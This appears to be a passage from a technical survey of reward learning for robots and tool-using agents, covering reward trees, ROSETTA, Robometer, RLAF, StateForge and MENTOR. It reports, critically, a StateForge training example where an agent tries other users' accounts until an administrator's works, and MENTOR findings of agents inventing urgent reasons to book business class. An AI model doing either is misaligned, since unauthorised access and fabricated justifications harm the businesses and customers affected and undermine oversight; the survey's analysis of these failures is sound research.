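*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) compared reward trees with neural networks on three simulated aircraft tasks. Each reward model learned from 1,000 comparisons by a simulated teacher. The table shows how much worse the resulting agents did than agents with direct access to the correct reward. A score of 0 means no loss, 1 means no better than random behaviour, and a negative score means slightly better than with the correct reward. The figures are medians over ten runs, and those for trees use the better of two ways of building them.

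| Task | Neural network | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fly in formation | 0.000 | 0.120 |
| Chase a turning aircraft | −0.030 | 0.040 |
| Approach a runway | 0.014 | 0.050 |

Agents trained on the trees performed somewhat worse on all three tasks than agents trained on the networks, even though the trees predicted the teacher's comparisons more accurately on formation flying and the runway approach. A reward model's accuracy on comparisons is therefore an imperfect guide to how well an agent will learn from it.

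The trees had about 20 leaves, few enough for a person to read in full. Bewley and colleagues examined the best tree for the chase task, which had 17 leaves. It correctly gave low rewards below an altitude of 50. It had not learned that the ideal distance from the other aircraft was 20, since the shortest distance in any of its rules was 43.3. The researchers also traced one suspicious leaf back to a single time step in one trajectory. But they could compare the tree with the correct reward, which a user with a new task could not do.

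*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) gives an example of a mistake that is easier to see in the reward than in the agent's behaviour. In CartPole, a standard test environment, a cart has to balance a pole without leaving its section of track. The simulated teacher's comparisons took both requirements into account, but in the training data the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the edge.

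The learned tree had only four leaves. It rewarded keeping the pole upright but had no clear rule about the cart's position. From the usual starting position, an agent trained on this tree did about as well as one trained on a neural reward model, so a person watching it would have little reason to suspect a problem. The missing rule would matter if the cart started near the edge.

Making a tree readable can also change the reward. During training, Kalra and Brown's tree spreads each step over several leaves. If a step has a weight of 60% on a leaf worth 1 and 40% on a leaf worth 0, its reward is 0.6. The readable version uses only the leaf with the larger weight, so the same step gets a reward of 1. Kalra and Brown describe a tension between the two versions, because the gradual rewards give the agent more guidance but are harder to trace to a few decisions.

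Neither kind of tree stores information about earlier steps, so neither can represent the coffee task unless a designer adds a record of progress, such as the state of a reward machine, to its inputs.

### ROSETTA: checking the robot instead of the reward

Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, in *ROSETTA*, present a system in which users don't have to read the reward at all. A person watches a video of a simulated robot arm and comments in their own words, for example by asking it to slow down or to put the red cube in the middle. The system then works as follows:

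1. A language model, GPT-4o, rewrites the comment as a clear instruction, using images of the robot's last attempt and the person's earlier comments. "No, get it to the center" might become an instruction to push the ball to the centre of the target.
2. GPT-4o plans a reward in stages, such as picking up the cube and then placing it.
3. Another language model, o1-mini, writes the reward as code. Further prompts ask it to correct common mistakes, and the system produces several versions.
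4. The system trains a robot on each of up to three versions, and the person chooses the best result from videos. They can then make another comment.

*ROSETTA* calls these comments preferences, but they are free-form requests rather than comparisons between two trajectories. The version presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 reports results for 116 of them. The robot controlled its movements directly in the short-horizon tasks and combined ready-made skills in the long-horizon ones.

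| | Short-horizon tasks | Long-horizon tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 80 | 36 |
| Success rate | 89.2% | 82.2% |
| Person was satisfied with the change | 84.8% | 88.8% |
| Average satisfaction score (50 is neutral) | 76.4 | 92.4 |

People were also more satisfied with ROSETTA than with two earlier systems, Eureka and Text2Reward, when each system had one attempt to respond to a comment. This comparison favours ROSETTA somewhat, because the other two were designed to improve behaviour on a fixed task over several rounds. When people only wanted a correction to the same task, the results were similar.

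#### Success at the wrong goal

The success rates measure how often the robot met the success condition in the generated code, which may differ from what the person asked for. Srivastava and colleagues found that ROSETTA sometimes ignored an unusually worded comment and returned almost the same reward as before. The robot then succeeded at the old task, so the success rate was high even though the robot hadn't made the change the person wanted.

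People also sometimes preferred robots with lower success rates. One person asked the robot to push a ball to a place beside a bin instead of picking it up. The robots with high success rates picked the ball up and put it there. The person preferred a robot that pushed the ball gently, even though it never got the ball to the target and so had a success rate of zero. Across the experiments, only 66% of the robots that people chose had the highest success rate among the options.

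Roboticists evaluated the code separately. They rated how well it matched the comment, from the rewritten instruction to the finished program, and the combined score was about 78% for both kinds of task. The score excludes comments the experts found hard to interpret. The study provides evidence about whether experts can assess reward code and whether users like the resulting behaviour, but it doesn't test whether users can read the code.

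For many users, watching the robot is probably the better check. A person who sees it deliver an empty cup will notice a problem that no analysis of the reward machine could find. But a video shows only what the robot did in one situation. In CartPole, a video from the usual starting position would not show the fault that was visible in Kalra and Brown's tree. A designer could combine both checks by using the reward machine to choose which situations to film, including ones where two plausible machines would give different rewards.

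#### Comments that depend on history

ROSETTA told its users not to give feedback that referred to earlier events, because the reward code had little or no access to the history of an attempt. It gives the example "pause your gripper 2cm above the sphere, then continue down". When the researchers tried this instruction, the most successful robots stopped 2 cm above the sphere and stayed there.

Reward code that uses only the current position cannot distinguish a gripper that has just arrived 2 cm above the sphere from one that has already paused there. Rewarding that position gives the robot an incentive to stay, but without the reward it has no incentive to stop. The stages in ROSETTA's rewards do not solve this, because the code has to infer the stage from the current observation. That works for picking up and placing a cube, where the cube's position shows how far the robot has got.

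A reward machine can represent the pause with three working states:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| approaching | gripper is 2 cm above the sphere | pausing | 0.2 |
| pausing | gripper has stayed there for one second | descending | 0.3 |
| descending | gripper touches the sphere | finished | 1.0 |

Once the machine reaches "descending", the robot earns nothing more for staying above the sphere and has to continue down to get the final reward. The one-second event needs a timer or a chain of extra states that counts the steps. A full version would also return to "approaching" if the gripper moved away too soon, with a penalty of 0.2 to cancel the first reward.

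A system could replace ROSETTA's reward code with a reward machine written by a language model, as in ARM-FM, and still let people judge the result from videos. ROSETTA's satisfaction figures do not show how well this would work, because its users were asked to avoid the requests that most need a reward machine.

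## Robometer: neural reward models trained on trajectory comparisons

A neural reward model can score a video of a robot without propositions, detectors or a finite-state machine. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, March 2026) presents a general-purpose model of this kind that learns partly from comparisons between trajectories. The user describes a task in a sentence, and the model estimates how much of it the robot has completed. Robometer can score many new tasks without further training, whereas REMAP has to learn every new reward machine from scratch.

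### How Robometer learns from comparisons

Robometer is built on Qwen3-VL-4B, a vision-language model with four billion parameters. Each training example contains a task description and two videos, each reduced to eight frames. The network predicts three things:

- progress, a number from 0 to 1 for each frame of the first video;
- success, the probability that the robot has finished the task by each of those frames;
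- preference, the probability that the first video shows the task done better than the second.

Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_preference + L_progress + L_success

The preference loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the better video. The progress target for frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames is t/T, so the second of eight frames has a target of 0.25. The network predicts a probability for each of ten progress levels, and training shifts probability towards the levels nearest the target. The success loss penalises wrong predictions about whether the task is finished.

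Robometer uses its progress estimate as the robot's reward. The preference output is not part of the reward, so comparisons affect the reward only by changing the network that both outputs share. Comparisons let the model learn from failed attempts, which have no obvious progress target.

A program builds the comparisons in three ways. It pairs a successful attempt with a failed one at the same task, or a higher-scoring attempt with a lower-scoring one. It also pairs videos of two different tasks and labels the one that matches the description as better. Finally, it pairs a successful video with a copy that plays partly backwards and labels the original as better.

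Training on reversed videos assumes that undoing a movement undoes progress. In the coffee task, the agent steps left to the coffee machine and then steps back. The second step reverses the first movement, but it is also progress. The difference is visible on camera if the robot is now holding a cup, but it would not be visible on a patrol, where reaching a location leaves no visual trace.

### How many labels came from people

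The training set contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with some videos of people. About 846,000 trajectories come from collections of expert demonstrations. Another 140,000 come from collections that mix successes and failures, and simulators produced 73% of these.

Liang and colleagues collected no new preference labels from people. They used two kinds of human judgement:

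- Evaluators for RoboArena, an earlier project that tested robot policies, had already scored how far each attempt got. This source provides 12,379 of the trajectories, and a program turned the scores into comparisons.
- The researchers watched ten videos from each data source and marked the frame where the robot completed the task, because operators often keep recording afterwards. They list 36 sources, which makes about 360 marks, and each source took them two minutes at most.

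Training ran for 6,500 steps with 64 pairs per step, or 416,000 comparisons. At five seconds each, a person would need about 580 hours to answer them. Robometer avoids this work because the way the program builds each pair determines the answer. But these comparisons train the model to recognize completion of a described task, not what a particular person wants. Someone who also cares about the decorations in the coffee task would have to mention them in the description. Even then, the model might miss damage to them, since its training included no safety labels.

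### Judging robot videos

*ROBOREWARD* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, January 2026) tested how well vision-language models can judge robots' attempts at tasks. Each model watched a whole attempt and scored it from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). The test used 2,831 attempts whose scores a person had checked.

Most robot datasets contain few failures, so the researchers created failed examples from successful ones. They used language models to write new instructions that a video would satisfy only partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot earns a low score for "clean the pot". The researchers also cut successful videos short. They combined these examples with the original successes and RoboArena's human-scored attempts to get 45,072 training examples, which they used to train two models, RoboReward-4B and RoboReward-8B.

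None of the 22 models did well on every kind of robot and scene. RoboReward-8B had the lowest average error, 0.67 points, but its error was 1.39 on videos of a two-armed robot. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.40 on one dataset and 1.49 on another. The next lowest averages after RoboReward-8B were 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.81 for GPT-5, and the worst model averaged 1.61. The general-purpose models in this test are at least a year old, so newer ones may do better.

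Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on 571 trajectories they recorded at three universities, in scenes absent from the training data. They measured ranking accuracy with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the correct order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Model | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.47 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.55 |
| Robometer, full training set | 0.64 |

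A version trained only to predict progress scored about 0.3, and adding comparisons that included no failed attempts raised this to just over 0.5. Examining both videos together, as Robometer does, also mattered. A version that scored them separately and used the Bradley-Terry formula reached only 0.33.

When the model had to pick the better of two attempts at the same task, it was right 82.5% of the time. When the two videos showed different tasks, it picked the one that matched the description 97.6% of the time.

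### Results on robots

Both teams used their models as the reward for training real robot arms. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Task | Before training | Rival reward model | Team's own model | Human rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a bowl from a rack to the table | 20% | 55% (RoboReward-4B) | 85% (Robometer) | not tested |
| Put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 20% | 20% (RoboReward-4B) | 70% (Robometer) | not tested |
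| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 10% (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) | 50% (RoboReward-8B) | 75% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 45% (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) | 80% (RoboReward-8B) | 90% |

On the bowl task, Robometer had 17 successes against 11, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference on the corn task, 14 against 4, is much less likely to be due to chance. Training on the bowl task took at most 45 minutes, and people had to step in only to reset the scene. RoboReward-4B often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, human rewards still worked better than the best model, especially for the toy monkey.

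*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses no manual reward labels and assumes that later frames of a successful video show more progress than earlier ones. It trains three separate models on data from 24 sources. One estimates progress, one judges whether the task is complete, and one decides which of two frames is closer to the goal.

They also compared several reward models under the same conditions, by using each to improve the same policy in a robot simulator:

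| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| RoboReward-8B | 53.4% |
| Robometer-4B | 57.4% |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 58.9% |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

The differences are small, and each result comes from a single training run, so the ranking could easily change. On real robots, the researchers used progress scores to choose which recorded attempts a policy should imitate. The success rate rose on all four tasks over 60 trials each, from 38% to 57% for putting a toy giraffe in a bowl and from 8% to 88% for pulling out a tissue.

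The progress model helped even though its individual estimates were poor. Its average error was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas always answering 0.5 would give about 0.27 if the correct answers were spread evenly. The researchers chose among recorded attempts by averaging the three highest scores from each, which was probably more reliable than using a single estimate.

### How much history the models use

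Wu and colleagues' progress model takes only the current frame and sometimes the first one as input, so it gives identical-looking moments the same score, regardless of what happened between them. Robometer uses eight frames, always including the first and the current one. In a four-minute video, the frames are about 34 seconds apart, so a brief event can fall between them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the model's memory of key events in very long tasks. Given the short instruction "Make coffee", Robometer's progress estimate tended to stall, but it rose steadily when the instruction listed the steps.

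The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) calls for future models to keep a compact record of which subgoals are complete, pending or no longer valid. A reward machine's state is a record of this kind.

Robometer's corn experiment already used what is in effect a simple reward machine, with two working states and Robometer as the event detector. A vision-language model split the task into two stages, and the robot moved from the first to the second when Robometer predicted success. The policy also received the number of the current stage.

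#### The Preference Transformer

A network can also learn from people's preferences how the past should affect the reward. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to read a trajectory step by step. At each step t it produces a reward rₜ that depends on everything in the clip so far, and a weight wₜ for how much that step matters. The score of a clip is

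R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H,

where H is the number of steps. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns two scores into a predicted preference. Unlike a network that scores each state and action separately, this one could give different totals to "coffee, then office" and "office, then coffee".

The researchers answered between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per task themselves, which took ten minutes or less for most tasks and up to two hours for the others. The table shows average scores for agents trained on different rewards.

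| Tasks | Each step scored separately | Recurrent network | Preference Transformer | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking through mazes | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The recurrent network can also use history, but it did worse than separate scoring on the robot arm, so being able to represent history does not guarantee a better reward. These tasks are also a weak test of memory because their hand-written rewards are Markovian. Teaching a one-legged robot to do a double backflip was a better test because the reward depends on how many rotations the robot has completed. The Preference Transformer succeeded at this with 300 human answers, while separate scoring failed.

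In the main experiments, the agents' policies used only the current state. Such an agent could not learn the coffee task even from a perfect reward, because the task requires memory. A reward machine provides that memory as well as the reward.

Kim and colleagues also found that their own answers often differed from those of a program that compared total rewards. On some of the easier tasks, the two simpler networks did better with the program's answers than with human ones, so results from simulated teachers can be misleading for neural models too.

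### Tracking progress through errors and recovery

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu et al., October 2026) introduced ReSTEP, a dataset for testing whether a model detects when a robot makes a mistake and recovers. It contains 3,156 recordings, about 15.7 hours, of one type of robot doing two jobs. In the first, the robot moves, flips and pushes parcels. In the second, it picks up medicine bottles, shows their codes to a camera and puts them in a basket. People marked the stages of each task and the frames with mistakes, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Every recording ends in success, so the benchmark does not cover mistakes that the robot never corrects.

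The correct progress value rises steadily within each stage and falls during a mistake, no faster than it was rising before. An average mistake in the bottle task lasts just under two seconds and lowers the value by roughly 0.1. The size of the drop depends mainly on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much work the robot has to repeat.

The researchers' own model, REMORA, has a recurrent memory that it updates with each new frame. Suppose an image fits two stages equally well, one with progress of 0.3 and the other 0.8. Most progress models would average these to 0.55, which matches neither stage. REMORA picks the likely value closest to its previous estimate, so if that was 0.32, it picks 0.3. This keeps the estimates steady, but it could also keep the model on the wrong stage after an error. Prob-IRM's machine-state belief would still include both stages as possibilities.

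In the table, error is the average distance from the correct progress value, and order is a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Model | Parcels: error | Parcels: order | Bottles: error | Bottles: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMORA | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.033 | 0.959 |
| REMORA, using the median estimate | 0.011 | 0.999 | 0.060 | 0.870 |
| Four frames from the last 3 seconds | 0.011 | 0.997 | not tested | not tested |
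| Four frames from the last 0.1 seconds | 0.015 | 0.986 | not tested | not tested |
| SARM | 0.018 | 0.988 | 0.035 | 0.978 |

SARM, an earlier model that also tracks stages, is the only outside model in the comparison. Its estimates were much less steady than REMORA's, but it ordered progress better on the bottle task. The versions with a fixed window of frames underestimated progress at the start of some parcel recordings, when the first stage was already complete.

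Recurrent memory itself helped little in these results. It reduced the error by only 3.3% compared with the three-second window, and Wang and colleagues made this comparison only on parcels, where one of the 196 test recordings contained a mistake. Choosing the value closest to the previous estimate helped more, cutting the error by 45% on bottles, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contained mistakes.

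#### Giving the model a list of subtasks

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, published in November 2026, provide stronger evidence that explicit structure helps. The user gives their model an ordered list of K subtasks. The model identifies the current subtask, estimates its progress p and calculates total progress as

P = (k + p) / K,

where k is the number of subtasks before the current one. When the robot is halfway through the seventh of nine subtasks, progress is 6.5/9, or about 0.72. If it then drops the screw it was inserting, progress falls to 6/9, or 0.67, and it keeps credit for the first six.

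On 50 new tasks, Grana's typical error was 0.180, compared with 0.227 for Robometer, the best of the other models. Each model then received 15 labelled recordings of a longer task. On an airplane assembly with nine subtasks, Grana was off by 0.31 subtasks and Robometer by 0.49. On a toy car with up to 18 subtasks, their errors were 0.26 and 0.32. The list also helped GPT-6, a general-purpose model, whose error on another toy car fell from 1.58 subtasks to 0.52 without extra training.

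Grana needs more human work than Robometer. Annotators spent about 1.5 minutes on each minute of video, so labelling 15 four-minute recordings would take around 90 minutes. Grana's list of subtasks is also a very simple machine, a single chain. The user can choose a different order, but the formula cannot represent a robot that completes the third subtask before the second. It also assumes that completed subtasks stay complete, so if a wing later fell off the model airplane, the robot would probably still get credit for attaching it. A reward machine could handle this with a transition back to the earlier state.

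### The five demands compared

The first section listed five ways a method that works on the coffee task could fail on a larger problem. The table compares reported results for each.

| Demand | Learned automata | Neural reward models |
|---|---|---|
| More machine states | REMAP's tests included machines with up to 14 states | Grana tracked up to 18 subtasks from a list supplied by a person |
| More propositions | Each new proposition can double the number of inputs REMAP has to consider | None needed; Robometer matched videos to descriptions 97.6% of the time |
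| Unreliable detectors | Prob-IRM's agents learned to visit three locations with 80% confidence, but did worse with four | No separate detectors; Robometer picked the worse of two attempts 17.5% of the time |
| Unreliable human answers | Shah tested random errors on one small benchmark language, with a simulated teacher | The Preference Transformer learned from its creators' answers; Robometer used no new human comparisons |
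| Realistic environments | REMAP's task experiments used gridworlds | Robometer and RoboReward trained real robot arms |

Neural models are clearly ahead on propositions and realistic environments. Their results on machine states are harder to compare, because none of the neural experiments tested a task whose subtasks could be done in any order. Ten such subtasks need 1,024 states, while eighteen in a fixed order need only about 18. Neural models also have better evidence on human answers, since Christiano and colleagues used contractors' comparisons as early as 2017. But Robometer's success provides little evidence about human error, because its training pairs did not depend on people's preferences.

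As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to compare a preference-learned reward machine with a neural reward model on the same benchmark or with the same number of human labels. *HELP* (2026) describes the available benchmarks as limited and fragmented even for robot progress models. In the closest comparison, RM-VLM beat several visual reward models, but its reward machines came from experts, not preferences. Label counts from separate experiments can't be compared directly because the tasks are so different. The Preference Transformer needed 300 human answers for a double backflip, while Shah and colleagues' learner needed about 219 simulated comparisons and 24 labels for a six-state machine that limits the number of zeros in a row.

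## RLAF and tool-using agents: automata beside neural rewards

An engineer can use an automaton and a neural reward model together. The automaton can cover the parts of a task that depend on the order of events, while the network scores everything else. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by using a known DFA to compare trajectories and training a reward model on those comparisons. This reverses the direction of REMAP, which starts from comparisons and recovers a machine.

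Such combinations may suit language-model agents especially well. These agents call tools, which are functions that do things like look up an order, book a flight or pay a refund. Each call has a name, arguments and a result, so a program can log many of the agent's events directly, whereas a robot would have to detect events with a camera.

### How RLAF turns a DFA into a reward

RLAF has two rules for scoring a trajectory. The simpler one is

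score = w_s × N_s − w_d × d,

where N_s is the number of subtasks the agent has completed in the right order and d is its distance from the next one. The weight w_s is much larger than w_d, so distance matters mainly between trajectories with the same number of completed subtasks. In the coffee task, with weights of 10 and 1, three unfinished attempts would score as follows:

| Where the attempt ends | Subtasks completed | Distance to the next subtask | Score |
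|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 6), with coffee | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| (4, 6), without coffee | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| the office at (4, 4), without coffee | 0 | 3 | −3 |

The other rule gives each DFA transition a value and adds up the values along the trajectory. The values come from a teacher, an agent already trained on the same task in a simpler environment. Each value is the average future reward the teacher expected when it made that transition. A designer can also combine the two rules.

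The sum includes steps on which no event happens, so it can favour slow attempts. Suppose an uneventful step with coffee in hand scores 0.8 and a delivery scores 1. An agent that takes two more steps and then delivers collects 2.6, while one that takes ten collects 9. This may not matter much in practice. In a test on 200 partial attempts at one gridworld task, agents continuing from the higher-scoring half succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the lower-scoring half.

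RLAF uses the scores only to decide which of two trajectories is better. It then trains the reward model with a ranking loss,

max(0, m − (R_better − R_worse)),

where each R is the model's discounted total for a trajectory and m is a margin. With a margin of 1 and totals of 2.0 and 1.4, the penalty is 0.4. It reaches zero once the better trajectory is ahead by at least 1. The model receives the DFA's state as an input, along with the environment's state and the agent's action, so it can give different rewards for reaching the office with and without coffee.

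In the static version, an untrained agent acts at random, RLAF ranks its trajectories, and the resulting reward stays fixed while the agent learns. Random attempts rarely get far into a long task, so these rankings may contain little information about its later stages. As the agent improves, the dynamic version ranks new trajectories and updates the reward each time.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

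Alinejad and colleagues prove that their method finds a nearly optimal policy under four assumptions:

- The DFA's rankings agree with the true objective, and the preferred trajectory is always better by at least some fixed amount.
- The reward model is flexible enough to reproduce the true ranking.
- After training, the model's total for most trajectories is within ε_r of the true total.
- The agent keeps trying every action in every combination of environment state and DFA state.

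The agent's expected total is then at most ε_r + ε_t below the best possible, where ε_t allows for the remaining trajectories.

The theorem depends most on the third assumption, which rankings alone cannot guarantee. Doubling every learned reward leaves the rankings unchanged but turns a total of 10 into 20. The sizes of rewards can change which behaviour is best, as in the earlier choice between three small jobs and one large one. The theorem also covers only finite environments in which the agent stores its estimates in a table, so it does not apply to the continuous experiments.

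### Results against reward machines and logic-based methods

The baselines include a hand-written reward, a reward machine and LPOPL, which derives rewards from a temporal-logic formula. Alinejad and colleagues mainly measure reward relative to the number of steps taken so far, which they report as learning curves.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Four gridworlds (forging a sword, defeating a dragon, crafting three tools, building a bridge) | dynamic version most efficient in two; both versions competitive in the other two |
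| The same four tasks with continuous positions | dynamic version best later in training |
| Mountain Car Collection, collecting items on hilly terrain | both versions beat all baselines |
| Warehouse Robotics, a five-step scanning and delivery job | both versions beat all baselines |
| Larger gridworlds, up to 20 by 20 cells | agents that used a teacher's transition values beat those that did not |

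These results are weak evidence that learned rewards are better than reward machines. The reward machine agent used ordinary Q-learning, without the counterfactual updates that account for much of reward machines' usual advantage. Its rewards are also unclear, because the main text lists 1 for each correct transition, while an appendix lists 5, and 10 for finishing. The printed formula for LPOPL assigns higher values to DFA states further from success, although the text describes the opposite. If the program followed the formula, it penalised the LPOPL agent for making progress.

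The last two environments are less demanding than they look. Warehouse Robotics describes each state with 12 numbers, but these include whether the robot has the scanner, has scanned the zone and has picked up the item. In Mountain Car Collection, the state includes a list of the items already collected. In both, the current state records most of the relevant history, so the agent hardly needs a DFA to remember it.

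### Is RLAF "human-independent"?

Alinejad and colleagues call their method a "human-independent alternative" to traditional reward modelling. A program compares the trajectories instead of a person, and it can produce as many comparisons as it needs (200 trajectories give 19,900 pairs). But people still supply the DFA, the propositions, the labelling function and the distance measure. The researchers acknowledge that the DFA requires knowledge of the task, and say they remove people only from the learning loop.

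The comparisons therefore contain no new information about what people want. If the DFA for the coffee task omits the rule about decorations, RLAF will never rank a trajectory lower for breaking a decoration, however many pairs it generates. It also cannot correct a false detection. Its learned reward can help an agent make progress between events, but that benefit comes from the distance measure, which a designer could also use to write intermediate rewards directly. A language model could draft the DFA, as in ARM-FM, but a person would still have to check that it matched the task.

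### StateForge: rewarding the right changes to a database

Tool-using agents provide a more practical setting for such methods. *StateForge* (Fei, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains them by checking what they have changed in a database. A program first carries out a sequence of tool calls and records the difference between the initial and final database. A language-model pipeline then writes a task description that specifies this result but not which calls to make.

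The reward for an attempt is

R_goal = M / (N + U).

N is the number of required changes, and M is the number the agent made correctly. U penalizes unintended changes, more heavily for larger additions or deletions. The full reward is 0.9 times R_goal plus 0.1 times a score for correctly formatted calls.

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop and must verify a customer's identity before paying. The task requires two database changes: marking the order as refunded and raising the customer's balance.

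| Attempt | M | U | R_goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| verifies identity and makes both changes | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| marks the order but doesn't pay | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| makes both changes and alters another customer's phone number | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| makes both changes without verifying identity | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |

The last attempt earns full marks because looking up a customer's details changes nothing in the database. If verification set a flag in the customer's record, the formula would penalise an agent that skipped verification, but not one that paid first and verified afterwards.

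A check on the final state cannot enforce rules about order, temporary changes that are later reversed, or who authorised an action. In one of StateForge's training examples, the researchers change a user's role so that the system refuses to remove an amenity from a hotel's record. The agent tries a moderator's account, which also fails, and then an administrator's, which works. It then restores the amenity, as the task requires. In a real company, this could be an unauthorised use of someone else's account, but the final database would look the same. Fei and colleagues state that matching the target does not show that an action was authorised or safe, and they leave constraints on intermediate behaviour to future work.

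Choosing demonstrations for efficiency can add to the problem. For each task and type of interaction, StateForge keeps the most efficient trajectory that passes its checks. This would favour agents that skip identity verification, unless one of the checks covers it.

#### What training on state changes achieved

The researchers built 544 environments and 1,697 tasks, which needed an average of 69 tool calls each. They first trained models to imitate successful trajectories, then applied reinforcement learning with the formula above. The table shows scores for two Qwen3.5 models on three benchmarks: τ²-Bench (customer service), DeepPlanning (shopping under constraints) and the multi-turn part of BFCL (function calling).

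| Model | Stage | Customer service | Shopping | Function calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | before training | 84.4% | 35.8% | 25.3% |
| | after imitation | 85.3% | 42.5% | 27.0% |
| | after reinforcement learning | 91.2% | 43.3% | 27.3% |
| 9 billion parameters | before training | 88.9% | 40.8% | 25.0% |
| | after imitation | 90.6% | 45.8% | 26.6% |
| | after reinforcement learning | 91.7% | 46.7% | 26.8% |

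Most of the gains in shopping and function calling came from imitation. The state-change reward helped mainly with customer service, where it raised the smaller model's score by 5.8 points. Fei and colleagues compared their data with other training data only at the imitation stage, so the results don't show whether this reward is better than others.

### Temporal rules for tool calls

Other researchers check the order of tool calls directly. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, start from a company's written manual, such as a set of rules for booking travel. One rule might require the agent to check the distance before making any booking. MENTOR works as follows:

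1. Language-model agents translate the manual into temporal-logic formulas and write test cases. A program looks for cases where the formulas and the expected answers disagree, and the agents revise them.
2. Another program converts the formulas into a graph of possible situations. In each one, it marks the calls that would break a rule and the calls that would make progress.
3. While the agent works, MENTOR follows its calls through the graph. It blocks calls that break a rule and suggests an alternative, such as checking the distance first.
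4. It also reminds the agent of unfinished duties and refuses to let it end the task before completing them, up to a limit on the number of calls.

MENTOR tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal. The refund agent needs to track each customer separately too, because verifying one customer should not allow payment to another. To do this, an ordinary reward machine would need a separate state for every combination of verified customers.

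Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and measured how often all five runs followed the rules and completed the task. The table shows results for two commercial models in four domains.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Haiku 4.5 alone | Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
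| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The scores rose in every case, but the standard errors are about five to eight points, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Suggestions seem to matter as well as blocking. Agents often repeated the same forbidden call under other systems that mostly blocked calls.

Some events are hard to detect even with tool calls, so MENTOR uses a language model to turn requests and written tool results into propositions. The source of these propositions matters because an agent's own account may be false. Agents without MENTOR, for example, often invented an urgent reason so they could book business class, and a refund agent might pass the identity check by copying the answers from the customer's file. MENTOR also checks only tool calls, not the agent's messages, and Anand and colleagues say it isn't suited to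 tasks that require talking with people. A refund agent that verifies identity in conversation would need additional checks.

#### Using a rule as a training reward

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use the same temporal rules to block calls, score completed attempts and train agents. Each rule has a weight, and an attempt's compliance score is

C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules / weight of all the rules).

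An agent that breaks one rule with a tenth of the total weight scores 0.9.

The blocking experiments covered seven models and used artificial tasks that required between 2 and 50 tool calls. When the program blocked a violating call with a warning but let the agent repeat it, compliance improved for five of the models. A stricter version that ended the attempt after three violations of the same rule gave the worst compliance for four of the seven, because agents could no longer recover.

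Elkoussy and Perez trained with a reward that weighted compliance at 0.5, the correct answer at 0.25 and similarity to a correct sequence of calls at 0.25. A four-billion-parameter model improved by 38 percentage points in accuracy and 17.5 in compliance on task patterns absent from training. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) describes a related reward that credits steps whose prerequisites the agent has already met.

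### Does reward teach an agent the hidden state?

A neural network might learn to track progress by itself, which would make an explicit automaton unnecessary. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tests this with automata whose states the agent cannot see. At each step, the agent chooses a symbol half the time, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol and earns a reward of 1 at the end if the automaton is in an accepting state.

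In one task, the number of 1s must be even. An agent that tracks the state can always succeed if it controls the last step, and succeeds half the time if it doesn't, so the best possible success rate is 75%. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, or 0.67 of that rate.

Allchin also trains a simple classifier called a probe to predict the automaton's state from the network's internal activity. The probe's recovery score is 0 if it does no better than always guessing the most common state, and 1 if it is always right. Reward and recovery can therefore be compared on the same agent.

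#### Which automata are hard to learn

The main distinction is whether a symbol can lead from two different states to the same state. In a permutation automaton, this never happens. The even-or-odd task is an example, because the agent has to keep count from beginning to end. In the coffee task, collecting coffee leads to "has coffee" whether or not the agent already had some, so earlier differences can disappear.

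Allchin generated 153 random automata and counted an agent as failing if its average recovery score was below 0.5.

| Type of automaton | Tested | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 |
| Other | 50 | 20 |

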